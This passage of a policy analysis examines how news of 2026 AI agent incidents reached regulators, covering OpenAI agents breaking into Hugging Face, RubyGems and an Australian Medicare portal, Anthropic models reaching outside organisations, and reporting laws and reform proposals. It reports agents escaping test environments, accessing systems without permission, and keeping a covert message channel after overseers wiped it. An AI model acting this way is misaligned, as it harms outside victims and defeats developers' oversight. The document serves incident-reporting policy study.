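Tesla also voluntarily publishes safety statistics, but more data does not necessarily leave the public better informed when companies choose their own measures. The senators' letter describes several of Tesla's choices that make FSD look safer. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of impact, while the order uses 30 seconds. It compared its own crashes in which air bags went off with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with an older national fleet.

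### Limits of the before-and-after comparison

The comparison gives fairly good evidence that the duty gave NHTSA better information. Before 2021, the timely notices it received of such crashes were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. Afterwards it received thousands of reports in a common format, some of which prompted investigations. The agency might have learned of some crashes anyway, particularly the worst ones, but probably later and in less detail.

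The data cannot show whether the order made the cars safer. Nobody collected a comparable national count before 2021. Since then fleets have grown, companies have repeatedly changed their software, and robotaxis have moved into new cities. A rise in reports could mean worse driving, more cars or better detection. The amendments of 2023 and 2025 also changed what companies had to report and when, so totals from different years are not directly comparable. Throughout this period, California's licensing rules, lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing companies to drive more safely.

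## How news of the 2026 AI agent incidents reached regulators and the public

In several of the AI incidents of 2026, the victim could not tell whose agents had entered its systems, and the developer did not know that its own agents were responsible. In the best-documented cases, agents that OpenAI or Anthropic was training or testing acted on outside systems without permission.

### Hugging Face

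On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what followed from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August:

- **16 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected it.
- **19 July.** OpenAI started investigating a break-in on its own systems.
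- **20 July.** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models had carried it out.

OpenAI made its role public within six days of Hugging Face's announcement. Euronews' *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (2026) had reported it by 22 July. This was the fastest disclosure among the cases with known dates, and it depended on a victim with a capable security team that had already published its findings.

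OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had seen models escaping their closed test environment in late May, about three months earlier, and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

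On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. The company deleted the messages the agents had been leaving for one another and reported a software flaw to the supplier concerned. Willison's timeline records no warning at that point to any authority or to other businesses the agents might reach. OpenAI had shared the vulnerability but not the incident that revealed it, and it would not have been expected to share more under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

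### RubyGems and the German-language website

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share code written in the language Ruby. On 12 May a member of its security team wrote publicly that RubyGems was dealing with a major attack involving hundreds of packages and had paused new sign-ups. He did not say who was behind the attack.

On 11 September, three researchers outside OpenAI concluded that the company's internal agents had uploaded the packages on 11 May (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). The researchers worked only from publicly available packages. They could not see the models' reasoning, and they do not know whether the agents stole any users' access keys.

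The evidence linking the RubyGems packages to OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but fairly strong. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, notes that many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. He is most persuaded by the packages' resemblance to the work of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own.

OpenAI agrees that its agents used the registry but disputes what they were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company called the tasks benign. OpenAI also said it had been unable to confirm the claim that its agents tried to exploit security flaws. The two accounts could both be true, because an agent with a harmless task can choose a harmful way of doing it.

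According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible, and Willison objects to this silence. He sees two explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face case, or it knew and chose not to tell the registry. OpenAI may instead have found the activity and classed it as harmless, which would be a failure at the decision stage. Outsiders can seldom observe that stage.

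RubyGems might have fixed the flaw sooner if OpenAI had contacted it in May. It published the fix on 22 July, more than two months after the agents apparently tried to exploit the flaw, and after somebody else had found it independently.

OpenAI had already acknowledged the agents that filled a disused German-language wiki with posts and used it as a discussion board. Four researchers, including the three who investigated RubyGems, made that case public in early September, and OpenAI then confirmed it. In both cases, outsiders connected the activity to OpenAI before the company did so publicly.

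### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case has the fullest record, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency, and publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

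| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority |
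| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears, nine days after the email |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public at the United Nations |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the victim. For about the first 55 days, the company apparently did not know about the activity, which it found while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs in a check prompted by the Hugging Face incident. It then waited another 29 days to tell the victim. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

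A two-step report is meant to solve this problem. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, Services Australia might have heard by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. A deadline that starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident would not have shortened the first 55 days.

The email was a poor warning because it described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. It did contain the main facts. OpenAI wrote that its model had gained access without a password, that its review had found no sign the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information, and that the company could brief the agency's security team. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach.

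The government was also slow. Services Australia took five days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness and 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. The documents also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. A public authority that is itself a victim has its own reasons to control when bad news comes out, and a rule that covers only developers doesn't address those reasons.

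OpenAI responded quickly to Albanese's announcement. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, it apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled its response. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, adds that the company set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. Before OpenAI named the four agencies, the public had heard mainly about one portal. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

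Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public. That is consistent with the rest of the record, in which OpenAI was slow to share information before publicity but forthcoming afterwards.

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic was the first to disclose that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing in the summer and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It is unclear when the company noticed the access or when it told the organisations, so the case does not show how quickly the news spread.

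Two other Anthropic cases, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the incomplete visa applications to the State Department, involved no hacking but reached public authorities. An official who receives a false tip or an incomplete application has no particular reason to suspect that it came from an AI developer's test, so the developer may be the only party able to recognise such an incident.

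### The delays compared

The table counts days from the event where the date is known.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew of its role | Victim knew | Authority knew | Public knew | Who broke the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May | Unknown | Of the attack: by 12 May (1 day). Of OpenAI's role: unknown, but not from OpenAI before September | AI Office: aware by 18 September, without a formal report | Of the attack: 12 May (1 day). Of OpenAI's role: 11 September (123 days) | RubyGems, then outside researchers |
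| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August (55 days) | 10 September (84 days) | Signals Directorate: 15 September (89 days) | 23 September (97 days) | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | July, by the 16th | 20 July | Of the attack: by 16 July. Of OpenAI's role: 20 July | AI Office: date unknown | Of the attack: 16 July. Of OpenAI's role: by 22 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German-language website | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AI Office: date unknown | Early September | Outside researchers |
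| Anthropic, three organisations | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, police tip | July | Late September | Early October | The police were the victim | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, visa form | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The State Department was the victim | By mid-October | Anthropic |

Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed quickly that they had been attacked. Hugging Face found out within days whose agents were responsible, while RubyGems waited about four months. A law requiring victims to report intrusions would have alerted an authority to both attacks, but the authority would have been no better able than the victims to name the developer.

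Deadlines would also have affected only the smaller part of the delay. In the Medicare case, about two-thirds of the delay leading up to the email came before OpenAI recorded the incident. In the case of the police tip, about two months passed before Anthropic noticed, and a few days or weeks after that. Better monitoring by developers would have saved more time in both cases than a shorter deadline.

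These seven cases are a poor sample because they include only incidents that became known. If an agent entered a neglected website, did little damage and left no signature, the incident would probably be missing. The sample also over-represents developers that look for incidents and publish what they find. OpenAI has the most entries partly because it searched its old records and because researchers had a reason to search for more. A company with no entries may have safer agents, or may not have checked. Willison asks how many more incidents remain undiscovered, which nobody can determine from public information.

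### What the reporting laws did

California's reporting law was in force throughout, but officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold. This is unsurprising, since nobody was hurt and no published account describes damage that was close to catastrophic.

The only other possible trigger was deception. The agents had used an unauthorised message board, and they found another way to communicate after OpenAI wiped it. This arguably subverted the company's controls, but OpenAI was able to find and delete the board, so it is weak evidence of deception. It is also weak evidence of increased catastrophic risk, which the law also requires for this trigger.

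California's reporting law did not require anyone to report the incident, but the state could still act once the news was public. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and sued the company in November over the hack itself.

EU law led OpenAI to notify the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, so the Code of Practice's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 25 July. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met that deadline because the date of its notice is unclear.

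In the RubyGems case, by contrast, OpenAI had submitted no formal report a week after the researchers published their findings. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* of 18 September. Whether OpenAI broke the law by not reporting depends on disputed facts. If the agents only fetched public information, OpenAI probably had nothing to report. If they tried to steal keys and failed, the event was a near miss, which the AI Act does not cover. A successful theft could have counted as a serious incident, depending on the harm that followed.

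Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office about the German-language website, although Hennis later found that it had filed a serious incident report about the wiki. OpenAI probably filed the report after mid-September. By then it had promised to disclose more, and the Commission had publicly warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. If so, publicity and pressure led the company to interpret the definition of a serious incident differently, even though the definition had not changed.

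Euractiv inferred from the unreported cases that OpenAI might be reading the duty fairly narrowly. The later filing complicates that inference, because OpenAI reported a harmless wiki but not an alleged attempt to steal keys. This suggests that OpenAI is not following any consistent threshold, or at least not one that outsiders can reconstruct.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, between the two main disclosures about Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave it documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026), as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

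Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests without naming the companies. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act that the first ones had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered three topics:

- security, including whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of
- evaluation by outsiders
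- how companies monitor the use of their models

The Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

By 6 December, the European Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information but had not opened formal proceedings, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A request for information requires a company to answer questions, while formal proceedings are a further step that could end in a fine. Several news reports called this an investigation, which is true only in a loose sense. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies".

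If proceedings do begin, they may not be about reporting. The requests concern containment, testing and monitoring, and Bloomberg's sources spoke of a possible failure to assess risks. The Commission could fine a company for letting an agent escape without deciding whether the company reported the escape on time. That would leave the meaning of "without undue delay" as vague as before.

The episode is still decent evidence that a voluntary channel should have legal powers behind it. The companies had cooperated, but the regulator found their documents inadequate and could require more information. Neither California's Office of Emergency Services nor the White House task force could do that after the Hugging Face break-in, because California's law did not cover the incident and the task force has no reporting law behind it. It is not public whether the companies' replies contained anything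 important that their voluntary documents had left out.

### Whether the AI Act reaches internal testing

To make a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers raised this objection in October because both companies' breaches happened during tests.

Their argument has some force. The Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and a model that exists only inside a laboratory is not there yet. If the exemption ended whenever a test went wrong, it would cover only research that didn't need it. Companies might also test less, or test dangerous abilities outside the Act's reach. Such a model can be far from a product. OpenAI described the Medicare agent as internal-only, without the safeguards that its public models have.

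People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they occurred during internal research. A test also arguably stops being internal once the agent operates on other people's servers.

The Hugging Face case is easier for the Commission because one of the models involved was already on sale, though Constantin noted in August that the EU's rules might not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI mainly blamed. For a purely internal model, the companies' reading of the text seems more accurate, though the Commission seems to explain the law's purpose better.

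California's law applies to frontier models that a developer uses only internally, but the Hugging Face incident did not cause enough harm to meet the law's threshold.

### METR's outside investigation

METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, published a second account on the same day OpenAI released its own report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents had reasoned and coordinated during a hack that lasted several days. METR staff members Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk produced it with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI linked to it from its announcement.

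OpenAI's and METR's accounts seem to have differed in what readers could learn from them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) is by a commentator who had reviewed OpenAI's report the day before. In his view, that report mostly confirmed known facts and said little about the company's decisions and safety culture. He thought METR's revealed much more about how the agents had behaved. He is one reader, and a firm critic of how AI companies approach alignment, but his comparison fits a common argument for outside investigations, that a company is not well placed to examine its own judgement.

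The report came 37 days after OpenAI learned of its models' role, which is quick for an investigation of this kind. That speed depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because outsiders cannot read an agent's reasoning unless the developer lets them. In the RubyGems case, three capable researchers had no such access and could not establish whether the agents had succeeded. The two investigations differed because of what the company allowed people to see, and companies will continue to control that access until a law gives investigators a right to it.

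### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara. Kara notes that people learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting duties, and takes this as a sign of serious gaps in those duties. That inference calls for some caution, because reports to the AI Office or to California are confidential and the public would not normally learn of incidents through them. The case for reform is stronger when it rests on particular incidents, as in the last column of this table.

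| Recommendation | Gap in the current rules | Where it mattered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The AI Act covers four grave harms, and California's law mostly requires injury or catastrophe | OpenAI saw models escape in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The AI Act's exemption for research and testing | Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic's three organisations |
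| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The EU does not require an outside investigation | METR examined Hugging Face only because OpenAI agreed |
| Make it easier to trace agents to those who run them | Developers' deadlines start only when they know their model was involved | RubyGems waited four months for an answer |
| Specify which data developers must keep | The rules leave much of this to developers | OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching old records |
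| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | A regulator can use a report against the company that filed it | OpenAI waited 29 days to finish its account of the Medicare breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry | One developer's agents reached RubyGems, Medicare and Hugging Face within about two months |

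The first two recommendations would have changed the most, because together they would have made the escapes in late May reportable, roughly seven weeks before Hugging Face announced its break-in. A regulator that received a report might have asked OpenAI why the evaluation was still running. It might also have filed the report and done nothing, as happened for days at a time with American crash reports, so a wider reporting duty needs staff who can act on the reports.

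If every agent had been required to carry an identifier that a website's owner could look up, RubyGems would have known within hours whom to call. But an agent that is already ignoring its instructions may also drop its identifier, and an attacker would remove it. Identifiers would therefore help trace careless agents more reliably than evasive ones, though several of the cases above did involve careless agents.

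These cases support the safe harbour less than the other recommendations. It is hard to know whether fear of lawsuits delayed OpenAI's email to Services Australia, since the company gives thoroughness as its reason. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face case quickly without a safe harbour, and California sued it four months later. Another developer could conclude that prompt disclosure invites a lawsuit, which is an argument for trying a safe harbour, and Kara asks only for a pilot.

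### Australia's plans and agents built on open models

Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a government taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies. The breach also strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027. OpenAI has offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents.

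The Medicare record suggests that a law would need to settle where a foreign developer should send a warning and how soon. An email to a public inbox technically counted as notice, but it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A single government office with staff on call could have shortened that delay without placing any new burden on developers. A duty to send preliminary findings within a few days of discovery would have addressed OpenAI's stated reason for waiting. Unlike California, Australia also has the difficulty that the developers most likely to cause such an incident are based abroad. Kwon appeared before Australian lawmakers, but OpenAI had commercial and political reasons to attend that a smaller company might not share.

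A law written around those developers would still leave out agents built on open models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records because their agents ran on systems they controlled. If someone builds an agent from an open model and runs it on a government website, the model's developer has no record of what happened and may never hear about it. The person running the agent has the records, but the duties in the EU's Article 55, California and New York fall on the companies that develop the largest models.

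The argument for covering these agents is that Services Australia would have needed the same warning whichever model had entered its portal. A reporting duty could fall on the organisation that operates the agent, perhaps only above a certain scale so that it does not cover every hobbyist. Cloud companies that rent out computing power might also have to keep enough information to identify their customers after an incident.

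The objection to such a duty is that careful businesses would comply, while operators who wanted to stay hidden would ignore it. A regulator could audit every frontier developer, but there would be far too many operators to audit them all. Reports from victims therefore matter more for open models, as do investigators who can work backwards from the traces an agent leaves, like the RubyGems researchers. None of the seven incidents in the table is known to have involved an agent that an outsider built on an open model. This may be as much because such agents are hard to trace as because they rarely cause trouble, given how long it took to identify OpenAI's agents.
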